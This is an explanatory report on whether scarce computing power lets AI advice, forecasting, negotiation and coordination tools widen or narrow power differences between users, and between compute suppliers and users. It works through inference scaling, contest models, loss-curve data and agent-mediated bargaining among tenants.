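# Whether AI decision tools widen or narrow differences in power when computing power is scarce

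## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI decision tool is an AI system that a person, company, government or other group uses to get advice, forecast events, negotiate or coordinate with others. Each use consumes computing power, which costs money and is sometimes scarce. These tools could narrow differences in power by cheaply providing the kind of help that used to require a lawyer or a staff of analysts. They could also widen those differences, because users who can pay for more computing power can often get more or better help.

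This question has two parts. The first is whether users who can pay for more or better AI help gain an advantage over those who cannot. The second is whether the few suppliers who control computing power gain power over everyone else.

### Decision tools and agents

A tenant uses a decision tool for advice when pasting a lease into a chatbot and asking which clauses are unusual. A shop owner uses one to forecast when a model estimates next month's sales before the owner places an order. In negotiation, the tool deals directly with the other side, as when a customer's software bargains with a telephone company and accepts any offer below a price the customer has set. Tools can also coordinate groups. If a company has overcharged a few thousand people, their tools could find that the complaints match, compare the contracts and arrange for everyone to complain or leave in the same week.

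The last two cases follow examples in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, where Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe what such tools could do. They expect the tools to give ordinary users the kinds of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. They think the main obstacle is no longer technical but comes from online platforms, which can block software that acts for a user and often do so in secret.

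Such software is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers build agents by connecting a model to memory, a web browser and other software, so that it can plan and act as well as answer. The chatbot that reads the lease is a decision tool but not an agent.

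### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power that AI models need. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally designed for computer graphics and performs many calculations at once.

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its performance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers, and it uses compute for every request.

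Suppliers count and price this use in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. A user typically pays for both the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading compute like a commodity, treats training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a running cost that grows with use. It reports that inference used over 60 per cent of the major providers' compute in early 2025. It credits this estimate to the research group Epoch AI, but the work it cites dates from 2023, so the figure is best treated as rough.

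Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. A chatbot's answer is one stream of text, and a server can process hundreds of users' requests together to reduce costs. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) explains that an agent works through a long sequence of steps and often writes thousands of tokens that the user never sees. Delegating a task to an agent therefore costs more than asking a chatbot for advice.

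A user can also get a better result on the same task by using more compute, which is called inference scaling. The model writes out longer reasoning before it answers, or tries several lines of reasoning and picks one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied at once answered "sugar cube". A model that first wrote out its reasoning took more time and tokens, but it compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues and correctly chose the coffee bean.

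How much the extra tokens help depends on the task. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that using inference compute well can let a smaller model beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems, but that the gains are not guaranteed and vary with the method of searching for and checking answers. Long reasoning can also become repetitive and unproductive.

### Open-weight models

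Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights. Anyone with enough compute can download and run these open-weight models, and no supplier can later withdraw them. Other developers keep their models closed, selling access over the internet without releasing the weights. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The capabilities of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, therefore stay exclusive for a limited period.

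Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can shorten that period. Some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

However, users still have to pay for the compute to run a model whose weights are free. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that open-weight models become somewhat less important if developers improve results mainly by using more compute each time a customer runs a model. If two people have the same model, the one who can afford a hundred times as many tokens may get better results. Ord also considers the possibility that laboratories use the extra inference compute internally, as part of training new models. Outside users would then benefit only when a laboratory released the resulting model.

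### Scarcity, prices and rationing

In this report, compute is scarce when users want more of it at current prices than suppliers can provide. For example, if suppliers can handle 100 million requests a day and users want to make 130 million, some mechanism has to eliminate the excess 30 million.

Suppliers can raise prices until enough users drop out. Some of these users had little use for the answer, while others needed it badly but had little money, and the price alone does not distinguish them. The owners of compute earn more on the 100 million requests they still serve. Compute rent is the income above the cost of supply that owners earn because compute is scarce.

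Suppliers can also keep the price unchanged and ration compute by setting usage limits, making customers queue, or choosing whom to serve. An equal limit on every account stops heavy users but barely affects light ones. A queue is worst for customers with deadlines. If the supplier chooses, access depends on its interests, and a large customer or a political ally may come first. Working out who lost from the compute shortage of 2026 therefore requires knowing how suppliers allocated the available compute, as well as how large the shortage was.

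### Power among users and power over users

Power here means the ability to secure an outcome that others oppose. The sociologist Max Weber similarly defined it as the probability that an actor can carry out his will "despite resistance", as quoted on the website Social Theory Applied.

Not everyone accepts this as an account of power in general. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, argues that social power is the capacity to effect outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, and that either group may be empty, so people can have power even when nobody resists them. This broader view is useful for group coordination, where help from fellow customers lets a customer prevail against a company. But the questions here are about differences in power, which are clearest when two parties want incompatible things.

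Under this definition, better legal advice may not give a tenant more power. If the landlord gets better advice too, both may understand their lease better while the tenant's chance of winning a dispute stays the same. In a 1640 passage that Abizadeh quotes, Thomas Hobbes took this idea to its limit by equating power with the excess of one person's power over another's, since equal and opposed powers cancel out. Relative advantage here means how much better one party does than a rival, as distinct from how much each gains.

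Power among users means the difference in power between parties who both use AI tools, such as a landlord and a tenant, two firms in a lawsuit or two governments at treaty talks. Those who control compute have power over all of these users. A cloud company can raise its price, cap use or close an account, and a government can forbid the export of chips. This is power in the sense of the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. The supplier may never have to refuse anyone, because a customer who fears losing access may change its behaviour in advance.

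These two kinds of power can change in opposite directions. If a company sells the same cheap assistant to every tenant and landlord, it may narrow the difference in power between them while making both groups dependent on the company.

### What "widen" means

Even with power defined, "widen" is ambiguous, because a difference in power can be measured as a ratio or as a gap. Suppose a single number measures how well each party can press its case. After AI tools arrive, the stronger party's score rises from 100 to 150 and the weaker party's from 50 to 90. The ratio between them falls from 2 to about 1.67, but the gap grows from 50 points to 60.

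Economists have had the same problem measuring income inequality. Ravallion (2018), in *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?*, shows that measures based on ratios and measures based on differences rest on different axioms, that neither axiom is right or wrong, and that the choice between them can reverse the conclusion. Between 1988 and 2008, the usual, ratio-based Gini index of world income inequality fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71, while a version based on absolute differences, scaled to start from the same value, rose to 0.90. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which measure to use either. When Ravallion asked 460 students to compare incomes of 1, 2 and 3 with incomes of 2, 4 and 6, 56 per cent called the second set more unequal, although the ratios are the same in both.

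For power there is a further test, which is who wins. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared two formulas for contests such as lawsuits, election campaigns and battles. In Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, C₁ and C₂ stand for the resources the two sides commit, and p₁ for the first side's chance of winning. In the ratio form,

p₁ = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

and in the difference form,

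p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

The constants m and k set how strongly an advantage in resources affects the result. The last two rows below use the scores from the example in place of the resources, with m = 1 and k = 0.02.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger party's score | 100 | 150 |
| Weaker party's score | 50 | 90 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| Gap | 50 | 60 |
| Stronger party's chance of winning, ratio form | 67% | 62.5% |
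| Stronger party's chance of winning, difference form | 73% | 77% |

The same improvement in tools helps the weaker party in one kind of contest and hurts it in the other. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit contests under near-ideal conditions, with full information and no places to hide, and the difference form to fit those in which information is poor and the stronger side tires or gets distracted. Under the ratio form, a party that brings nothing always loses to an opponent who brings anything, but under the difference form, with the same k, it keeps a 12 per cent chance against an opponent at 100. Anyone claiming that AI tools widen differences in power therefore needs to say which measure they mean, and preferably which kind of contest.

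### Availability, quality and quantity

A single score also doesn't show where an advantage comes from. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, revised August 2026) breaks the advantage into parts. It defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and results that can follow when some people have AI agents and others do not, or when some have better agents or more of them.

An agent is available to a user when two conditions are met. First, somebody must offer it to the user, the law must permit it, and the infrastructure to run it must exist. Second, the user must be able to use it, which price, language or lack of skill may prevent.

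Quality covers the model's general ability, its speed, its reliability, its access to outside software and data, and its disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. One of these qualities can improve without the others. Cheaper inference could make strong reasoning widely affordable, but a bank or platform could still decide whose agents may connect to its systems.

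Small differences in reliability per step can lead to large differences in how often an agent completes a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the task, it finishes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it finishes about 61 per cent of the time. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which reduces the effect.

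Quantity is the number of agents a user can run. Many agents can try different approaches to a problem at once. Sharp and colleagues cite work in which adding agents improved results, with larger gains on harder tasks. They also cite evidence that the returns may fall sharply when the agents are similar, because their outputs overlap. Several varied but less capable agents may outperform a single better one, so a user with a small budget is not always at a disadvantage.

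Two users with the same agents may still get unequal results, since one may know the subject better or supervise the work more carefully. People with few alternatives are also likely to depend on agents most, so a fault or an interruption in service hurts them most.

Researchers have studied unequal access to computers and the internet for decades under the name "digital divide". Sharp and colleagues see two ways in which unequal access to AI agents differs. First, people can delegate at scale, and someone who runs many agents in parallel is more like the head of a workforce than the owner of a better tool. Second, agents can compete directly with one another, bidding or bargaining on their users' behalf, so the quality of the agents may decide a contest that once depended on the people. Experiments that match stronger agents against weaker ones test this claim.

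This inequality is not entirely new, since the rich have always been able to hire more and better people. The paper concedes that societies tolerate large disparities in access to lawyers and financial advisers, and leaves open whether unequal agents call for a stricter standard. But a new lawyer takes years to train, whereas a user can start another copy of an agent at once if there is compute to run it. Compute is therefore the natural limit on how many agents a user can run, which is why scarcity so directly affects this form of inequality.

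Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses, because suppliers gain customers with cheap versions and earn more from premium ones. They do not predict that agents must widen existing divides. Where extra quality brings little benefit, a "good-enough" version may do for most purposes. They acknowledge that much of this is projection, since automated negotiation and large-scale delegation are largely unmeasured.

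### Kinds of evidence

The answer to both questions depends on how much advantage extra compute gives, how long most users lack access to the best systems, and who decides on access. No single kind of evidence covers all three.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Which way an advantage moves under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold, or how large the effect is |
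| Controlled experiments | Whether better or more AI help causes better results on a set task | Whether the effect lasts once people choose their own tools and rivals adapt |
| Measurements of supply, price and use | Who holds compute, what the tools cost and who uses them | Whether unequal use leads to unequal power |
| Cases of restricted access | That somebody could limit access, and did | How common such decisions are, or what would have happened without them |

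## What theory says about the advantage that more inference compute buys

Until late 2024, spending more than about a dollar a day on a chatbot bought little extra quality, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as the poorest person on the corner, and that no amount of money buys a better one.

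Developers could offer this equality because most of their costs came before the first sale. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, costs the same whether ten people or ten million use the model. Serving one more customer costs little, so developers set low prices to attract many. Inference scaling shifts the cost to each question, and by early 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference compute. Ord concluded that this period of equality, the Coca-Cola era of AI, was over.

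### What extra inference is worth

Ord offers a rule of thumb for the size of the effect, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times the inference compute does about as much as five times the pre-training compute, since 10^0.7 is about 5. In the October 2025 version of the argument, written for the research centre GovAI, Ord gives a range of 3 to 10 times instead. These figures are rough because they rest on research from 2021 and 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

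The benefit also varies by task. Extra inference helps most on tasks where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that would take a person long, methodical work. Much of what decision tools do is harder to check. Nobody can verify a forecast until the outcome is known, and a negotiator may never learn whether a tougher opening offer would have succeeded.

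Even on suitable tasks, the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. Some techniques reach a plateau where more compute no longer helps, so a buyer with 100,000 times the usual compute may have no use for most of it. Developers have been raising these plateaus quickly. On the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini, and its scores did not level off. It scored 76 to 88 per cent, while o1-mini and o1-preview scored 8 to 13 per cent. But the models also differed in their training, so inference accounts for only part of that difference.

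A small inference budget is more useful when its owner can choose which problems to spend it on. A user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on one hard problem and the normal amount on everything else. The GovAI report describes this as a danger, because someone who needs only a few answers, for example about biological weapons, can spend heavily on each. Concentrating a budget also helps a tenant with a single court case against a landlord who has to divide a budget among two hundred.

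When compute is scarce, heavy users also leave less for others. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks.

### Inference at deployment and inference during training

All of this concerns inference at deployment, when a customer uses the finished model. Developers can also use inference during training, and Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system built by Google DeepMind. Its base model took a position as input and produced candidate moves and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search program then called this model thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves but took much more computation. DeepMind trained the next version to predict those better moves without the search, and repeated the cycle.

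After 40 days and 29 million games, the system had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final model was still rated 3,055, which is professional strength. The developer had run a great deal of inference once, during training, and the model kept part of the benefit afterwards.

If language models improved in this way, every customer could get the benefit at the ordinary price. But the developer would have it first, and could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. Ord doubts that the method will transfer easily, because as of October 2025 no laboratory was known to have used it successfully on language models.

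### A model in which small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that the returns to compute diminish so steeply that even a company whose spending grows exponentially will eventually have little advantage over those with "meek" models, which are trained or run on a small, fixed budget.

They measure performance by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss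 of 0.69, and one that gives each a quarter has a loss of 1.39. This measure is also called log-perplexity.

The model starts from a published estimate of how loss depends on training compute:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 1.7 is a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. The first term is the excess loss above that floor, and halving it takes about 87 times as much compute.

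Gundlach and colleagues then add three growth rates. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. Both developers benefit from these two trends, so the small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The leader also increases its investment by a factor of 3.57 a year, so its effective compute grows by a factor of about 14. The investment figure is the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022, divided by the 1.4 for hardware.

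If both start with compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

gap = 1070 · [(3.92^t · C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t · C₀)^(−0.155)]

At first the gap widens because the leader moves down the curve faster. Later it narrows because the leader has little excess loss left to remove. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 · ln 3.57) ≈ 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

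The table works this through for a small developer with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations at the start.

| Years | Leader's budget ÷ small budget | Small developer's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
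| 10 | 336,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |

By year ten, the leader spends $336 million on a training run, and its advantage in loss is less than half its peak.

The time to the peak is counted from when the small budget was last enough to train a leading model. For $1,000, the paper's date is 2017, so the gap peaked around 2020. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the formula gives a peak after about nine years (the paper's figure is about ten), though the gap still eventually closes.

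When two rivals' budgets stay in a fixed proportion, such as ten to one, the gap between them shrinks by about 19 per cent every year from the start.

### A fixed budget for running models

Most people never train a model, so Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who can pay a fixed price per token, such as one cent per million tokens. They assume that inference gets nine times cheaper each year, which is a low estimate, and that this lets the user run a model nine times larger each year. Training a model well takes compute in proportion to the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more data. The training compute behind the best model the user can afford therefore grows by a factor of 9² = 81 each year, or about 227 after multiplying by 2.8 for algorithmic progress.

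The leader's effective compute grows by only 14 a year. A user whose best affordable model starts with a thousandth of the leader's effective training compute would catch up in about two and a half years. The calculation partly counts algorithmic progress twice, which the paper acknowledges. Without the factor of 2.8, catching up takes just under four years. (The printed formula for this gap subtracts its terms in the wrong order, but the paper's explanation makes the intended result clear.)

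To check this against real models, the paper compares the best score of any model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with the best score among models priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens. The two scores converged quickly. The evidence on training budgets was much weaker. When the number of parameters was used as a stand-in for training compute, the gap between small and large models appeared to stay constant or even grow.

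This version of the model covers a narrower question than Ord's. It fixes the price of each token and shows how good an AI model the user can run, but it does not account for how many tokens the user can buy.

The paper treats the number of tokens separately, assuming that inference compute multiplies training compute and so has the same diminishing returns. Under Ord's rule of thumb, ten times the inference compute counts as five times the training compute, which in this framework reduces excess loss by 22 per cent. A thousand times the inference compute reduces it by 53 per cent. The two arguments are compatible on these assumptions, because money buys better answers even though each further improvement costs much more than the last.

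### Where the convergence depends on the measure

The gap closes in this model, but the ratio in the last column of the table keeps growing. After ten years, the small developer's excess loss is seven times the leader's. Whether the advantage has narrowed therefore depends on which of the two we use to measure it, as it did for income inequality.

Gundlach and colleagues also measure the difference by how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years, so the models become harder to tell apart, but a sentence or two of ordinary text is still enough.

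The result also depends on algorithms spreading freely. If the leader instead keeps all of its algorithmic progress secret, and the small developer benefits only from cheaper hardware, the peak comes after 5.8 years instead of 3.3, and the gap at the peak is 2.7 times as large, with the other numbers unchanged. Real developers fall between these extremes.

Data may be easier to keep private than ideas about model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made compute 12 times as effective over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as effective. If those effects multiply, compute became about 1.9 times as effective each year, well below the 2.8 times that Gundlach and colleagues assume. Because Patel and Han used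 public data, anyone could have had these gains, but a laboratory that buys or creates better data can keep it to itself.

### Contests between users

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" identifies competition as the main weakness in its argument. An opponent looks for situations that the other side handles badly, rather than presenting a random sample of text, and a small difference in ability can decide who wins, as in a running race. The paper cites research on board games suggesting that players with exponentially growing compute might keep extending their lead over rivals, at least until both approach perfect play.

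Hirshleifer's ratio formula, which economists also call a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, shows how much this matters. With x and y for the two sides' compute and r for the exponent, the first side's chance of winning is

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

A higher r makes an advantage in compute more decisive.

| r | Chance of winning with 10 times the compute | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 61% |
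| 0.5 | 76% | 91% |
| 1 | 91% | 99% |

The low value of r is roughly what the loss formula implies. If a side's strength is the inverse of its excess loss, and extra inference follows Ord's rule, then r is 0.155 × 0.7, or about 0.11. A side with ten times the compute then wins only slightly more than half the time. But the chance of winning may rise more than proportionally with strength. If it depends on the ninth power of strength, r is close to 1, and the same modest difference in prediction wins about nine contests out of ten, even if returns to training diminish exactly as the loss formula predicts.

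Go is a contest of this kind. The trained AlphaGo Zero rated 2,130 points higher with search than without it. By the standard formula for converting ratings to odds, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000. If the search used between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much compute, r was between about 1.3 and 1.8. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which make search unusually effective. A rent negotiation has no fixed rules or clear winner, and both sides may gain from it, so r for bargaining has to be estimated from experiments that match stronger agents against weaker ones.

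A high r also encourages both sides to spend more. In a Tullock contest between two equal parties, each does best by spending r/4 of the prize's value. In a dispute over $10,000, that is $250 each when r is 0.1 and $2,500 each when r is 1. Each party has a 50% chance of winning in both cases. But when r is 1, a party that can't afford $2,500 has less than a 50% chance, even if it uses the same model as its opponent.

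### Long tasks

Small differences can also grow without an opponent, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task that a single error ruins. Here one agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent.

| Steps | Better agent succeeds | Weaker agent succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | 15 |

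On a single question the agents are almost interchangeable. Over 20 steps, the better one succeeds about three times as often.

Gundlach and colleagues tested a similar case by requiring several correct answers in a row on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The leader's advantage lasted longer when the task required more answers, though in their model long tasks delay convergence but do not prevent it. The largest gap became smaller with longer tasks, which they attribute to their data. No model scored above 80 per cent, so even the best could expect to get five answers in a row right only 33 per cent of the time.

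Repeated attempts can offset a weaker agent's disadvantage if the user can recognise a correct result. On a 20-step task the weaker agent succeeds 12 per cent of the time, but four independent attempts give it a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, slightly higher than the better agent's chance with one attempt. Four attempts by the weaker agent may therefore beat one by the better agent when writing a computer program that has good tests, but a letter to an opposing lawyer can be sent only once. Copies of the same agent also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller.

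### The fall in pre-training loss in 2026

New data from the leading laboratories cast doubt on the assumption of diminishing returns. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pre-training loss to encourage developers to adopt a shared measure of progress. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

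Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The formula in the meek-models paper predicts that if compute grows steadily, loss will fall by less each year than the year before. Making loss fall seven times as fast from the same point on the curve would require raising the yearly growth factor of effective compute to the seventh power, for example from doubling every year to growing 128-fold every year.

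There may be a less dramatic explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the seven-fold figure compares a period of catching up with a period of stalled progress, and is weak evidence about the long-run curve. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test sample was small.

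The graph also plots loss against time, but the claim of diminishing returns is about how loss changes with compute. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would test the claim directly.

More fundamentally, the meek-models argument relies on loss, which misses much of what makes recent models useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss measures a model after pre-training but before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI also reports that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss. Two models can therefore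 have the same loss even though one gains far more from extra inference.

Two broad indexes of capability show no break in trend to match the sudden fall in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens, and improving this skill can raise test scores even when loss barely moves. If they are right, the value of a larger token budget depends on the model as well as the task, and the users who gain most are those who can afford both a model that reasons well and the tokens it needs to do so.

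Developers who can't afford a larger pre-training run can also keep improving their models through progress outside pre-training, though perhaps at half the pace. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) found that the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models with the same pre-training loss rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

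The revival of pre-training also weakens Ord's argument, which assumed that pre-trained models would improve slowly, if at all, and that most progress would come from inference at deployment. Better pre-training improves all of a model's answers, including those that use the least inference compute. Users with small budgets benefit once they can buy access to the model, so richer users' advantage would depend more on how long they have access before others do.

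## What theory says about cheaper coordination for large and small groups

A landlord can decide on a rent increase alone. A thousand tenants who want to resist it have to find one another, agree on a demand and share the costs, so they may lose even if each of them has tools as good as the landlord's. If AI makes this coordination easy, it could narrow the difference in power.

### Why large groups find it hard to organise

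Economists call the costs of making a deal transaction costs. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, lists them: finding the people to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. One of his examples is an English lawsuit between a confectioner with noisy machinery and the doctor next door. The court gave the doctor the right to stop the machinery. But if the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with it. If the confectioner had won, the doctor would not have offered enough to stop it. If bargaining costs nothing, the machinery keeps running either way, and the ruling affects only whether the confectioner has to pay the doctor.

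Economists later named this result the Coase theorem. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), Coase never meant to offer a theorem, and costless bargaining was little more than a "convenient fiction". Two neighbours may be able to bargain cheaply, but factory smoke can affect a vast number of people, and Coase thought private deals might then cost so much that government regulation would work better.

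In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) analyses collective goods, which benefit every member of a group whether or not they helped to obtain them. He gives three reasons why larger groups do worse at obtaining these goods. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, so has less reason to help. One member, or a few, are less likely to gain enough to pay for the whole effort. Organising also costs more, because there are more people to contact and bargain with.

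Suppose a landlord has overcharged tenants by $200,000 in total, and a lawsuit to recover it for all of them costs $30,000. If there are three tenants with equal claims, each is owed about $67,000 and would gain even after paying for the lawsuit alone. Olson calls such a group "privileged." If there are 1,000 tenants, each is owed $200, and nobody will spend $30,000 to recover $200. Olson concluded that very large groups normally get nothing unless somebody forces the members to contribute or gives contributors a separate reward.

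The sociologist Pamela Oliver disputes this in *Paradox of group size*, arguing that it conflicts with empirical research and that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. Olson himself allowed that a group does better when some members have much more at stake than others. For example, a few tenants with large claims might pay for everybody.

### What it costs to coordinate 1,000 tenants

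AI tools most directly reduce the third of Olson's obstacles, the cost of organising. *Design sketches* (2026), a series by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes possible tools. One is a mediator that interviews each member of a group privately, works out where they agree, and revises a proposal until most of them can accept it. Another gives each person an AI agent that negotiates for them.

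The cost depends heavily on which of these designs a group uses. A mediator interviews each member once. If every member's agent talks to every other member's agent, a group of n people needs n(n − 1)/2 conversations. The table assumes that each interview or conversation uses 20,000 tokens at $5 per million tokens, so each costs ten cents.

| Members | Interviews by a mediator | Cost | Cost per member | Talks between pairs | Cost | Cost per member |
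|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $1 | $0.10 | 45 | $4.50 | $0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $100 | $0.10 | 499,500 | $49,950 | $49.95 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.10 | 49,995,000 | $4,999,500 | $499.95 |

A small group can use either pairwise talks or a mediator, but a large one can afford only the mediator. A real mediator would also have to combine the interviews and return to people with drafts, but even ten rounds of interviews with 1,000 tenants would cost only $1,000, or 2 per cent of the cost of pairwise talks. If scarcity raised the price of compute tenfold, a single round of interviews would cost each tenant $1, while pairwise talks would cost each about $500.

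A cheap mediator reduces only the cost of organising, which Olson kept separate from the cost of the collective good itself. At $100, the mediator costs less than the $200 a single tenant is owed. If organising were the only expense, any one tenant would gain by paying for it alone, and Olson's large group would become a privileged one. But someone still has to pay for the $30,000 lawsuit.

The tenants' agents could collect pledges, with each tenant promising $30 if enough others do the same. Olson considered a similar scheme and thought it would fail. If the plan can succeed without everyone, each tenant may leave the others to pay. If it requires everyone, any tenant can demand a bribe for joining. Faster negotiation doesn't remove either temptation. Software that shows who has paid might help, since Olson accepted that people are more likely to contribute when others would notice if they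 didn't.

Using a mediator takes less computing power than pairwise talks, but it also concentrates control. Whoever runs the mediator can see what every tenant would settle for and decides which proposal the tenants see first. Pairwise talks spread this information more widely.

### Bargaining by AI agents

The most optimistic version of this argument is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can make deals for them within seconds. For example, a delivery truck's agent could pay a fee to drive down a street where a child has asthma, or choose another route if the fee is too high.

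Krier's example for large groups is a factory that wants to increase its emissions. It may now be easier to pollute a poor neighbourhood than a rich one, because poor residents have little individual bargaining power and are expensive to organise. Krier expects the AI agents of 10,000 residents to form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting the pollution. He compares the coalition to a digital union that can counterbalance concentrated wealth.

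A resident could still block a deal by demanding an absurd sum. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately state the least they would accept and software turns these figures into one offer to the developer. He argues that because everyone gets the same price, homeowners who overstate their minimum only risk losing the deal.

This doesn't work in every case. Suppose a building is worth $12,000 to a developer, and three homeowners would accept $1,000, $2,000 and $6,000 to allow it. The deal is worthwhile because the owners' losses total only $9,000. But if all three must agree and all get the same price, the developer would have to pay at least $6,000 each, or $18,000 in total, and will refuse. The third owner's figure sets the price, so that owner may gain by exaggerating. If the club instead pays each owner the amount they asked for, all three have a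 reason to exaggerate.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy. More compute doesn't change this, because people still have reasons to hide what they want.

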